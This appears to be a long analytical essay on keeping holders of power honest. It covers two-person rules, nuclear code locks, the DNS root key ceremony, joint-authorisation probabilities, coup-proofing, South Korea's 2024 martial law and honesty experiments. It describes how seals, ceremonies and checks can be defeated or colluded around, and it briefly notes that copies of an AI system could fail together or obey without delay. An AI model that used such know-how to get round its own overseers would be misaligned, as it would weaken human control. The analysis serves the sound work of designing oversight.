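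The three keyholders can still steal. An army can make this harder through separate custody, for example by storing the rifles in one building and their bolts in another, with different keyholders. It can also put numbered seals on the crates and log who opens them. Seals and logs don't keep anyone out, but they should show the next person that someone has been in. Seals often fail at this. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of 120 types of seal. The testers defeated all of them in ways that the usual inspections would have missed, taking about five minutes on average and using materials from a hardware store.

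### Two people and a code

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its critical parts. Both people must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong, so a guard without that knowledge doesn't qualify as the second person. In the control centres for American Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

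A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that protects against people who already have the weapon. Around 1960, some American nuclear bombs in Europe hung from allied aircraft with little more than a sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with one. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons there. The weapon will not arm without the right code, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after a few wrong guesses. The code is held elsewhere by people other than the soldiers guarding the weapon, so stealing a usable weapon requires help from both groups.

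Britain does not use such codes on its missile submarines. When a government adviser proposed coded locks in the 1960s, the Royal Navy objected to the suggestion that its senior officers might defy orders. A launch still requires several crew members to cooperate, but Britain relies on their honesty, without the additional safeguard of a lock that the United States uses.

### Signing the internet's root key

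The internet has a directory that turns names such as example.org into numeric addresses. Its top level, the root zone, lists the servers responsible for endings such as .org. Digital signatures let a computer check that an entry is genuine, and these checks depend on a single secret key. Someone who could secretly use that key could make forged entries pass the checks. If he could also intercept people's traffic, he could send a bank's customers to a fake website.

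ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps copies of the root key at one site in California and another in Virginia. The key's operator is an ICANN affiliate that uses ICANN's staff and property, according to the *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) from IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, has separate keys for everyday signing. The root key signs those keys at a ceremony about once a quarter.

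A month or two before a key signing ceremony, Verisign prepares a file of the keys that need signatures, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). On the day, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the room together, because neither may be there alone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes a cage inside the room with two safes, one containing the signing device and the other the smartcards that activate it. A different official knows the combination to each safe, and nobody may hold both roles.

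The smartcards are in deposit boxes with two locks each. The administrator has the key to one lock, and a crypto officer has the key to the other. Crypto officers are members of the internet's technical community who work for neither ICANN nor Verisign. Each site has seven of them, and the device needs cards from three. Every card has the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), so anyone who gets hold of three cards can use them.

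The participants then check that the file came from Verisign. Either a Verisign representative reads out a code computed from the file, or the computer traces the file back to the previous request. The device signs Verisign's keys, and the staff switch it off. Before anyone leaves, the device and cards go back into the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

A ceremony needs at least nine people. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) allowed four and a half hours for the ceremony in Virginia on November 12, 2026. IANA published the script, the computer logs and the footage from three cameras.

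### Who could defeat the ceremony

A secret signing by the normal route would take at least seven people: three crypto officers, the administrator, a witness and the two officials with the safe combinations. They would also have to get past the cameras and alarms, perhaps with help from the system administrator who holds the alarm codes.

The procedure lets staff break open a safe or deposit box, because people lose keys and forget combinations. In principle, a smaller group of an administrator, a witness and a corrupt locksmith could therefore reach the device and the cards by force, without any outsider's consent. But the break-in would be slow and obvious. When the lock on one safe failed in February 2020, a certified locksmith took two days to drill it open, even with the manufacturer's own method, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). The crypto officers would find the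 damaged boxes at the next ceremony, and ICANN could replace the key. The outsiders' locks therefore protect the key much better against secret use than against open seizure.

Two months after the safe failed, the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home. InfoQ (2020) reported a plan for Californian staff to force open the deposit boxes, possibly with a locksmith. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four outside representatives instead sent their keys to the staff, who stood in for them. With the approval of ICANN's board, the ceremony covered nine months instead of the usual three (The Register, 2020). The outside representatives had agreed to the arrangement, but for one day the staff held everything they needed to use the key-signing key.

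Dishonest staff at Verisign could put a key of their own into the file without breaking in. Honest participants would probably sign it, because the checks only establish that the file came from Verisign.

IANA (2026) reported a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. This is good evidence that the staff follow the procedure, but it can't show what they would do if offered a large bribe.

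### How many holders to require

Joint authorisation is a rule that an action needs the consent of several people. Suppose that n people hold keys, any k of them can act together, and each is corruptible with probability c, independently of the others. The chance that at least k are corruptible, so that they could misuse the keys, is

P = Σ C(n, j) cʲ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from n. If two people hold keys and both must agree, the formula reduces to c². If three of five must agree, it is 10c³(1 − c)² + 5c⁴(1 − c) + c⁵. The table's first four columns of figures give the chance of misuse for different values of c. The last column gives the chance that enough holders are corruptible to block an action that should go ahead.

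| Rule | c = 1% | c = 20% | c = 50% | c = 80% | Can block, c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 4% | 25% | 64% | 36% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 5.8% | 50% | 94.2% | 5.8% |
| Three of seven | 0.003% | 14.8% | 77.3% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Five of five | almost 0% | 0.03% | 3.1% | 32.8% | 67.2% |

Requiring three of five holders to agree makes misuse about a thousand times less likely than with a single holder if 1% of people are corruptible, but more likely if 80% are. Any majority rule reduces misuse only when fewer than half of people are corruptible, because most of the holders will usually be of whichever type is more common. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the equivalent result for juries in 1785, showing that larger juries do better only if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong.

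Using the root key requires only three of seven crypto officers, which is less than a majority, so the rule becomes less safe than a single holder once c passes about 26%. The low threshold lets a ceremony go ahead even if four officers are ill or refuse to come. ICANN can accept this risk because the officers also need the staff to let them in.

Requiring unanimity makes misuse least likely at every value of c, but it lets any one holder demand payment for his consent. If a base needs five signatures to release its winter fuel, one officer can delay the fuel by refusing to sign until he is paid. With c at 20%, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the five would do this. The Polish parliament had a similar problem from 1652, because a single deputy's objection could void all of a session's laws. Foreign powers paid deputies to object, and Poland did not abolish the rule until 1791.

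When holders are self-interested, c depends on the size of the bribe, although the formula treats it as a fixed share of the population. If each of five holders would lose 10,000 in expected wages and penalties by cooperating, c is close to zero for a bribe of 5,000 and close to 100% for a bribe of 20,000. If their losses differ, a briber who needs three of them can choose the three who would accept the smallest bribes. Joint authorisation therefore makes theft by such holders more expensive but not impossible.

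The formula also assumes that the holders fail independently. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both to help. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Requiring two managers gave little more protection than requiring one, because the same threat worked on both. Several copies of one AI system could also fail together.

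### Insiders at guarded sites

Nuclear sites have some of the strictest access controls anywhere, yet Bunn and Sagan report that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. One of the thieves, Leonid Smirnov, had worked for many years at a Russian plant before he took 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. The locks may still have helped by stopping outsiders, which would leave only insiders able to steal.

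Guards committed 41% of the insider thefts in one database of guarded non-nuclear sites. They may be no less honest than other staff, since they also have more access and often work when nobody else is around. But hiring more guards doesn't necessarily make a site safer. If each guard can steal alone and 1% are corruptible, a site with 10 guards has a 10% chance of employing at least one corruptible guard, and a site with 50 has a 39% chance.

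After India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, sent the army against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple in 1984, she received death threats and was given extra guards. Officials proposed moving her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, but she refused because she thought it would damage her reputation as a secular leader. On October 31, two of these bodyguards killed her. One was her favourite and had guarded her for years, and the other had joined recently. The officer in charge of her security said that its reorganisation had aimed to prevent an attack from outside.

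The guards who killed Indira Gandhi weren't after money, and neither was Nidal Hasan, the army psychiatrist who shot dead 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years, Hasan had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors. His superiors still gave him good reviews, because removing an officer took a lot of work and he was about to transfer to another base. Two counterterrorism offices knew about his emails to a foreign extremist, but each believed the other was monitoring them. A self-interested superior has good reason not to report a colleague, since reporting takes time and loses him goodwill, while the benefits go mostly to other people.

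Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He had warned fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did.

In a study of computer sabotage by insiders that Bunn and Sagan cite, 97% of the saboteurs had previously behaved in ways that worried supervisors or colleagues. The figure excludes employees who behaved just as strangely but never did any harm, so it doesn't show how reliably such behaviour predicts sabotage. If there are many of these employees, a manager who follows up every warning will spend most of his time on false alarms.

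In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, an American site that stores enough uranium for thousands of bombs. They got through four layers of fences and set off several alarms. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking alarms had been broken for months. Guards inside the uranium building heard the protesters hammering on the wall and assumed it was construction work.

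Years earlier, the company guarding Y-12 cheated on mock attacks by telling its guards the targets up to three weeks ahead. High scores on such tests helped it earn $2.2 million in bonuses.

In one survey, most nuclear security experts thought a single insider was a highly credible threat, but none thought the same of several insiders working together. Yet conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, and in 1998 a group at a Russian weapons plant tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Bunn and Sagan therefore recommend designing security to withstand a small group of insiders. They chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their evidence helps explain how safeguards fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

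### Who looks after the lock

Every lock depends on the people who install it, repair it and decide who gets a key. The locksmith who fits an armoury door could keep a copy of the key, and the technician who services the alarm could leave it off. At one Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff turned off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door set it off, so anyone who knew the routine could have planned to carry out uranium that day.

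Joint authorisation also depends on trusting the manufacturer of the equipment. Wessels and Arends (2026) explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that ICANN had to retire a root key it generated in 2023 because the manufacturer was ending support for the signing devices. ICANN moved to another vendor's devices and generated a new key. A dishonest engineer at either vendor might be able to build in a weakness that no participant in the ceremony would notice. ICANN can reduce this risk by letting outsiders check the equipment, and it already publishes the operating system of the signing computer. The signing device is harder to inspect because its makers design it to resist being opened.

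The people who set the rules for a lock can also weaken it. A committee approves all changes to the root key policy and any deviations from it, so it could approve a rule requiring only one crypto officer. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that American commanders had kept the missiles' unlocking codes at eight zeros until 1977 because they worried more about delays in a war than about unauthorised launches. The Air Force has denied ever using that code. If Blair was right, the commanders in charge of the lock had effectively disabled it.

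The people who set the rules can also exempt themselves from them. The two officers in a Minuteman control centre check each other and confirm that a launch order is genuine, but the president can give that order without anyone else's consent.

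## Armed forces: deterring a seizure of power

A dismissed tax inspector leaves his office because the police would otherwise remove him. The government can call in the army if the police mutiny, but it has no stronger force to use against the army. A general can threaten a disobedient colonel with a court martial only because other soldiers will arrest the colonel. So the government must rely on the rest of the army to protect it from any part that rebels. Coded locks can stop soldiers from arming a nuclear weapon, but a coup needs only rifles and vehicles, and an army without ready access to those can't fight a war.

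### What it costs to keep guards loyal

Suppose that a guard earns w a year and values money a year from now at δ times the same sum today. By the same calculation as for a ruler who takes money every year, a job that he keeps indefinitely is worth w/(1 − δ) to him. The guards protect wealth of T, and any m of them acting together can seize it and share it equally. A self-interested guard stays loyal if

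w/(1 − δ) ≥ T/m

With pay of 50,000 and δ at 0.95, the job is worth 1 million. If the guards protect 50 million, deterring a seizure at that pay requires that no group smaller than 50 be able to take the money. If ten guards could take it, each would get 5 million, and the state would have to pay each guard 250,000 a year to keep them loyal. For 1,000 guards, that comes to 250 million a year to protect 50 million. It is much cheaper to divide the keys and weapons so that ten guards can't take the money.

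The calculation assumes that a guard who leaves will never earn anything again. If he could earn 40,000 elsewhere, he gives up only his wage premium of 10,000 a year, worth 200,000 in total, and the group must have at least 250 members. The calculation also assumes that the theft always succeeds. If half the attempts fail and the plotters then lose only their jobs, a group of 25 is large enough to deter them. Prison or execution would deter smaller groups too, provided that the other guards carry out the punishment.

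A leader can keep most of the money, but each of the others still wants at least 1 million, so 50 million can satisfy at most 50 people, however it is divided. This limit holds only if everyone involved knows they are helping to seize power. A colonel who tells 200 soldiers that they are responding to a terrorist attack doesn't have to pay them anything, so m is the number of officers who know the truth.

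A government is also worth more than a vault, because whoever holds it collects taxes every year. If the plotters can take 50 million a year indefinitely, the prize is worth 1 billion and the group must have at least 1,000 members.

*Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson, 2010) models how much a government spends on its military when it knows that a strong army could stage a coup, according to *The Economics of the Military*, iiG's summary of the project. A government can reduce this risk by paying soldiers more or having fewer of them. A small army costs less to keep content and may be too weak to hold a capital against the police and a hostile crowd, but it is also weaker against an invader. Costa Rica abolished its army after a civil war in 1948, which few countries with dangerous neighbours would risk. High pay works only if soldiers expect it to last. Soldiers who have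 just won a war may expect cuts, and they then have less to lose by attempting a coup.

### Joining the side that will win

Most officers in a coup didn't plan it and have to decide quickly whether to join. In *Seizing power*, Singh (2014) treats their decision as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what he expects the others to do. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that an officer often can't tell whether a coup is succeeding, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

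Suppose an officer on the losing side loses 100, joining a successful coup brings him 10, and staying loyal to a government that survives leaves him where he was. He does better to join if he thinks the coup has more than about a 48% chance of success. If the government promises 20 to everyone who stays loyal, the threshold rises only to about 52%. Once a coup has begun, pay therefore has little effect compared with what officers expect one another to do.

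Singh argues that coup plotters succeed by convincing the rest of the army that they have already won, which is why they so often seize the broadcasting station first. He draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. His study of ten coups in Ghana distinguishes between those started by generals, by middle-ranking officers and by ordinary soldiers. Generals have an advantage because they can call a meeting or issue an order without arousing suspicion.

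A government can use the same methods to stop a coup. In February 1981, Spanish civil guards took the parliament hostage and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia, while other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and told the army to defend the constitution. Officers now knew that he opposed the coup and that the other officers knew it too. The general withdrew his tanks, and the hostage-takers surrendered the next day.

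### Rival forces

Many rulers set up a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militia, that does not answer to the army's commanders. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. It makes a coup harder to coordinate, because plotters in the army must also win over or defeat a force they don't command.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin tested counterbalancing the army with a rival force, using data on the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who had done this. But a new force can provoke a coup attempt by officers who resent the competition for money and status. It also makes a coup more likely to turn into a civil war, since the second force has weapons and a reason to fight on. Rulers who already fear a coup are the most likely to create a rival force, so some of the extra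 attempts might have happened anyway.

In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir built up a militia, the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019 the two forces removed him together, and in 2021 they jointly overthrew the government that followed. In April 2023 they went to war with each other. Like Tirole's worker and engineer, two armed forces can collude against the principal who wanted them to check each other. The army and the militia had no one above them to settle how they would share the proceeds.

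### Monitoring and punishing soldiers

Armies can also disobey without attempting a coup. Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) treats civilian leaders as principals and the military as their agent. Officers who dislike a policy may shirk, Feaver's term for exaggerating what the policy would require, leaking the plans or carrying it out slowly. Whether they shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely the civilians are to notice, and whether they expect punishment. He argued that American officers shirked more after the Cold War because they expected less punishment, particularly from President Clinton, who had avoided service in Vietnam and had little standing with them.

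President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly opposing his policy in the Korean War. MacArthur was hugely popular, but he gave up his command. Truman couldn't have removed him if the troops had taken his side, so the dismissal depended on other officers obeying MacArthur's successor. Self-interested officers would do that only if they expected their colleagues to do the same. Feaver's account is therefore better at explaining how to manage an army that accepts dismissals than why an army accepts them.

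Some states have a special agency to look for disloyal soldiers. General Chun Doo-hwan ran South Korea's in 1979 and used it to seize power. In 2024 the commander of its successor, the Defense Counterintelligence Command, organised teams to arrest politicians. His orders came from the elected civilian president, whom the army was supposed to obey.

### South Korea's night of martial law

President Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly that had been cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. Investigators later reported that he had spoken of martial law at a dinner in March 2024 and that his defence minister had objected. In September, Yoon replaced the minister with Kim Yong-hyun, whom he had known since high school.

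South Korea's constitution allows martial law in a war or a comparable emergency, after the cabinet has deliberated. The president must lift it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so to keep it in force, Yoon had to hold the votes against it below 151. On the evening of December 3, he called some of his ministers together. Several later testified that he told them his decision without asking for their views, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

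Yoon declared martial law on television at 22:27. Kim told commanders by video link that he would punish anyone who disobeyed. About an hour after the declaration, the army chief, Park An-su, issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's.

The police mostly obeyed. Around 1,900 officers closed off the Assembly, and some members climbed over fences to get in. At the Seoul police command centre, a senior officer who had passed the bar exam said the decree had legal effect in an emergency. The city's police chief then ordered his officers to follow it, according to testimony in The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*.

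The special forces' helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him the purpose of the flights. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, estimates that this delayed the troops by 40 minutes. They landed shortly before midnight and later broke windows to enter the main building, where staff held them off with furniture and fire extinguishers.

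General Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the special forces, told the Assembly two months later that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to "drag out the people inside" (The Korea Times, 2025). Kim Yong-hyun claimed that he had told commanders to bring out *yowon* (personnel), which sounds like the Korean word for lawmakers. Kwak had sent the troops in, but three days after the declaration he said he had defied the order to drag people out because it was clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024).

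Yoon told Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, that soldiers could shoot if necessary to get into the Assembly, according to the indictment described in CNA's *South Korea ex-commanders jailed up to 18 years over martial law* (2026). Lee passed on the order to remove the lawmakers. One of his officers, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, told approaching troops to wait at the far end of a bridge instead of crossing to the Assembly. A special forces officer, Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, had the same order but made little effort to carry it out. He later testified that keeping order in the Assembly was not the military's job, according to Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?*

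Other troops went to the National Election Commission to look for evidence of election fraud. One group took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems. Won recounts that all seven members of the Defense Counterintelligence Command's legal office objected to seizing the servers. Some soldiers who went anyway stopped at a convenience store and ate instant noodles until the Assembly had voted, according to The Korea Times (2024). In the army's First Corps, the chief legal officer advised that an order to set up a joint control room with the police was illegal. The corps sent no troops, though other units did.

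The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, blockaded the Assembly but ignored a request to track down politicians for arrest. The deputy head of the intelligence service refused to help with the arrests, although Yoon had phoned him personally.

At 01:02, the 190 members who had got inside, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to leave about ten minutes later. Prosecutors say Yoon told Lee to keep going because he could declare martial law two or three more times. But the cabinet lifted it at about 04:30, and the soldiers had not fired a shot.

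### What the courts decided

The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. Criminal courts in Seoul have since convicted him and many of those who carried out his orders. The table lists the main sentences for insurrection, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) and *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

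| Person | Part in the events | Sentence at first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Led the insurrection | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Planned it and sent the troops | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | Organised teams to arrest politicians | 18 years |
| Lee Jin-woo, capital defence commander | Passed on the order to remove lawmakers | 15 years |
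| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Blockaded the Assembly | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae, special forces group commander | Led troops into the building | 12 years |
| Park An-su, army chief | Issued the decree | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-geun, special forces commander | Sent troops, later testified against Yoon | 9 years |

Yoon appealed, arguing that declaring martial law was not in itself an insurrection. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the appeal court is due to rule on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). The Supreme Court has confirmed a separate seven-year sentence, partly for violating ministers' right to deliberate and for using his bodyguards to resist arrest. In another case, the courts found that he had ordered drone flights over North Korea to create a pretext for martial law.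 An appeal court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 in December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

### Law or reluctance

The law gave Yoon's opponents a clear way to stop him. In Weingast's model, a written constitution helps people agree on which acts to resist, and the Assembly's vote did this for an army that was already hesitating. The vote also gave the soldiers a respectable reason to go home. But a president ignored a similar vote in 1952, according to *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a column on a constitutional law blog. And on the night of the Assembly's vote, the police lawyer in Seoul took the law as a reason to keep the gates shut.

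Military lawyers' independence can look like a problem to civilian leaders. In *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) wrote that the war on terror had worsened relations between America's civilian leaders and its armed forces, especially the military lawyers. Yoo had written legal opinions for the Bush administration. In South Korea, however, officers who did whatever the civilian commander-in-chief wanted would have helped him close parliament.

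The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police, according to the English text of the verdict in *SPECIAL NOTE: The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025). The judges who sentenced the five commanders in September 2026 explained the lack of violence similarly, according to Choi (2026), reporting in Korean for iNews24. Without the delays, the troops could have reached the chamber before enough members did, and automated forces might not have delayed. The reluctance of soldiers and police probably mattered most in the two and a half hours before the vote, and the law after it.

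Reluctance may reflect self-interest rather than principle, however, because an officer who cares only about his career and doesn't know who will win does well to move slowly. Afterwards he can claim that he was on his way or that he was holding back, depending on whether the president or parliament wins. The lawyers and the intelligence official are better evidence of principle, because they refused openly while Yoon was still in control and could have punished them. The airspace controller also refused early, but he may just have been following routine.

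Self-interested officers also had reason to fear prison. In 1996 a court convicted Chun and other former generals for their coup and for the army's killing of many protesters in the city of Gwangju in 1980. Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) links the resistance in 2024 to the memory of Gwangju and to the effort to hold people to account for the killings. But Chun spent only about two years in prison before he was pardoned, and an officer who was sure Yoon would win had little to fear from the courts.

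The recent sentences will affect what officers do next time. In February 2026 the trial court ruled that people who knew nothing of a plot beforehand can still be guilty if they recognise its purpose while taking part. This gives a self-interested officer a stronger reason to refuse at the start. The first special prosecutor decided not to charge Colonel Cho, who held his troops at the bridge, but a second indicted him in August 2026 for mobilising them in the first place, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. His lawyers say that he took the order for an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and kept his men back on purpose. If a court gives him a sentence close to those of the officers who went into the building, an officer who has already begun to obey will have less reason to stop.

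## Honesty without supervision

The South Korean officers who stalled on the night of martial law may have acted out of principle or self-interest. Experiments can separate the two motives by letting people break a rule for money when nobody could find out. If Byrnes is right that about 99% of people follow norms for their own sake, hardly anyone should take the money.

Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that human brains have an innate reward for other people's approval, which also responds when someone only imagines what friends or idols would think. A clerk alone with the cash box can therefore feel proud of not stealing from it. But Byrnes thinks people can take pride in almost any norm, so a police officer who admires colleagues who take bribes might feel proud of taking them too.

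### Dice that nobody else can see

The most common test, which Weisel and Shalvi ran with pairs, uses private die rolls. Researchers cannot detect an individual lie, but they can tell that some people lied if a group reports too many high-paying numbers. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies in which people reported a private die roll, coin flip or similar result. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If a die pays from 0 to 5, honest reports average 2.5, and people who lie as much as possible all claim 5. The finding would then correspond to an average claim of about 3.1. Higher stakes made little difference, though even the highest were only around 50 dollars.

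Abeler and colleagues also compared explanations for this restraint and found that the data best fit the one in which people dislike both lying and looking like liars. The second motive is less reassuring, because a participant who claims 4 instead of 5 to seem believable is only protecting his reputation.

Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, estimated the share of people who are honest, which an average doesn't show. In their experiment, 2,568 students in 23 countries reported a die roll and were paid in proportion to the number they reported, except that a 6 paid nothing. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, and an honest person rolls one a sixth of the time, so if 50 of 600 students report a 6, about 300 of the 600 are honest. The number of 5s gives an estimate of the maximisers, the students who always claim the highest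 payment. If all 600 were honest, about 100 would report a 5. If 190 do, the extra 90 are maximisers who rolled something else. About five-sixths of maximisers roll something other than a 5, so there are about 108 in all.

By this method, an average of 48.9% of students were fully honest, 16.2% were maximisers and the rest lied a little. The instructions told students to roll twice and report only the first roll, but many seem to have reported the better of the two. Reporting the better roll also produces extra 5s, which the method wrongly attributes to maximisers. If everyone who lied a little reported the better roll, the same reports would imply that about 40% of students were fully honest, 52% reported the better roll and only 8% were maximisers.

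Neither version supports the 99% figure if following norms means telling the truth. If it means only that a norm restrains a person to some degree, the figure is between 84% and 92%. The game may also understate how honest people are in more serious matters, because a lie cost only the researchers and some students may have seen lying as part of the game.

The share of fully honest students ranged from 4.3% to 87% across the 23 groups. It was lower in countries that had more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud in 2003, at least eight years before the experiments, so the students can't have caused those problems. The share of maximisers ranged from 0.3% to 38.3% but was unrelated to a country's record. A corrupt society may therefore lead ordinary people to bend rules more often without producing more people who take everything they can.

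The figures for single countries are imprecise. With about 110 students in each group, one more report of a 6 raises the estimated share of honest students by more than five percentage points. In *Cut From the Same Cloth* (2016), Heather Mann and colleagues ran a different die game with students and café customers in five countries. They found similar, limited dishonesty in all five, with no meaningful link to a country's level of corruption.

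### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019) tested people who didn't know they were in an experiment, in *Civic honesty around the globe*. Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, museums, post offices, hotels, police stations and other places with a reception desk in 40 countries. Each assistant told an employee he had found the wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it, and left. The wallets were clear plastic cases with a key, a grocery list and the supposed owner's business cards. Some also contained money worth $13.45.

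Employees given a lost wallet wrote to the owner 40% of the time when it held no money and 51% when it held a small sum. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried wallets with 94 dollars, and the rates were 46% with no money, 61% with the small sum and 72% with the large one. Self-interested employees would have kept the money and ignored the wallets without any, since writing to the owner takes effort. Most of the 279 economists whom the researchers asked to predict the American results did not expect the rate to rise with the amount of money.

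Fear of punishment doesn't seem to explain the pattern, because security cameras and witnesses made no meaningful difference. When the researchers collected some of the wallets, more than 98% of the money was still there. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to try to return a wallet with a key than one with the same money and no key, which suggests that they cared about the owner. In surveys, people also said keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing if it held more money.

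At most 28% of employees in those three countries kept the 94 dollars, and probably fewer, because some who didn't write may have been busy or forgetful. They had also received the wallet through their jobs, as officials receive public money. But the person who handed it in had just set them a good example by not keeping it, as Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas teaching project, points out. Scientific American adds that the study doesn't show what passers-by do with wallets they find in the street.

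Average reporting rates ranged from 14% to 76% between countries, with China among the lowest. Qian Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Chinese cities and also went back for the wallets. Employees emailed the owner about as rarely as in the original study, but most had kept the wallet safe for him to collect. Email rates are therefore a poor measure of how honesty differs between countries, though the effect of adding money doesn't depend on that comparison.

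### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

Diplomats' parking in New York provided a natural experiment in how officials behave when a rule is not enforced. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let staff of the United Nations missions ignore parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) reports that in five years they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over 18 million dollars in fines. Kuwait's nine diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, and Egypt's 24 averaged 141. Japan's 47 diplomats and Norway's 12 had no unpaid tickets.

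Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption left more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel estimated that a move from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's was associated with about 80% fewer violations. But a country's reputation is a weak predictor of how any particular mission behaves. The simple correlation between reputation and unpaid tickets was only 0.18, and Colombia and Ecuador had no unpaid tickets despite their poor reputations. In *Narrow Replication of Fisman and Miguel's (2007a) ‘Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement’*, Albergaria and Fávero (2017) reanalysed the data with a method suited to its many zeros and confirmed the original findings.

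In October 2002 New York City gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates of cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid violations fell by about 98%. Most offenders had evidently ignored the rules because they expected no penalty. Diplomats also collected more tickets the longer they stayed, and the increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries. Perhaps their norms weakened when nobody enforced them, or perhaps they had at first believed that they had to pay. In either case, an official's good behaviour in his first year is weak evidence of how he will behave in his fifth.

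### Psychopaths and ordinary cheats

Byrnes describes the 1% of people outside his 99% as sociopaths and similar, and psychiatric surveys have found roughly that share. Jeremy Coid and colleagues (2009) estimated that 0.6% of adults living in British households were psychopaths. Ana Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of the general population and got 4.5%, but only 1.2% from studies that used the checklist most clinicians prefer.

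These figures don't measure how many people are self-interested in the sense that matters for safeguards. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines a lack of remorse with traits such as impulsiveness, and an impulsive person often breaks rules even when doing so is against his interests. Most of the diplomats with unpaid tickets were surely not psychopaths, and a tax inspector can love his family, feel guilt about many things and still take any bribe that seems safe.

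An experiment at an American telephone fundraising company gives a better idea of how common such people are at work. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied how often the company checked the pledges its callers reported. Callers could earn more by inventing pledges. When checks became rarer, a significant fraction of employees cheated more, as a self-interested agent would, but many others did not change their behaviour.

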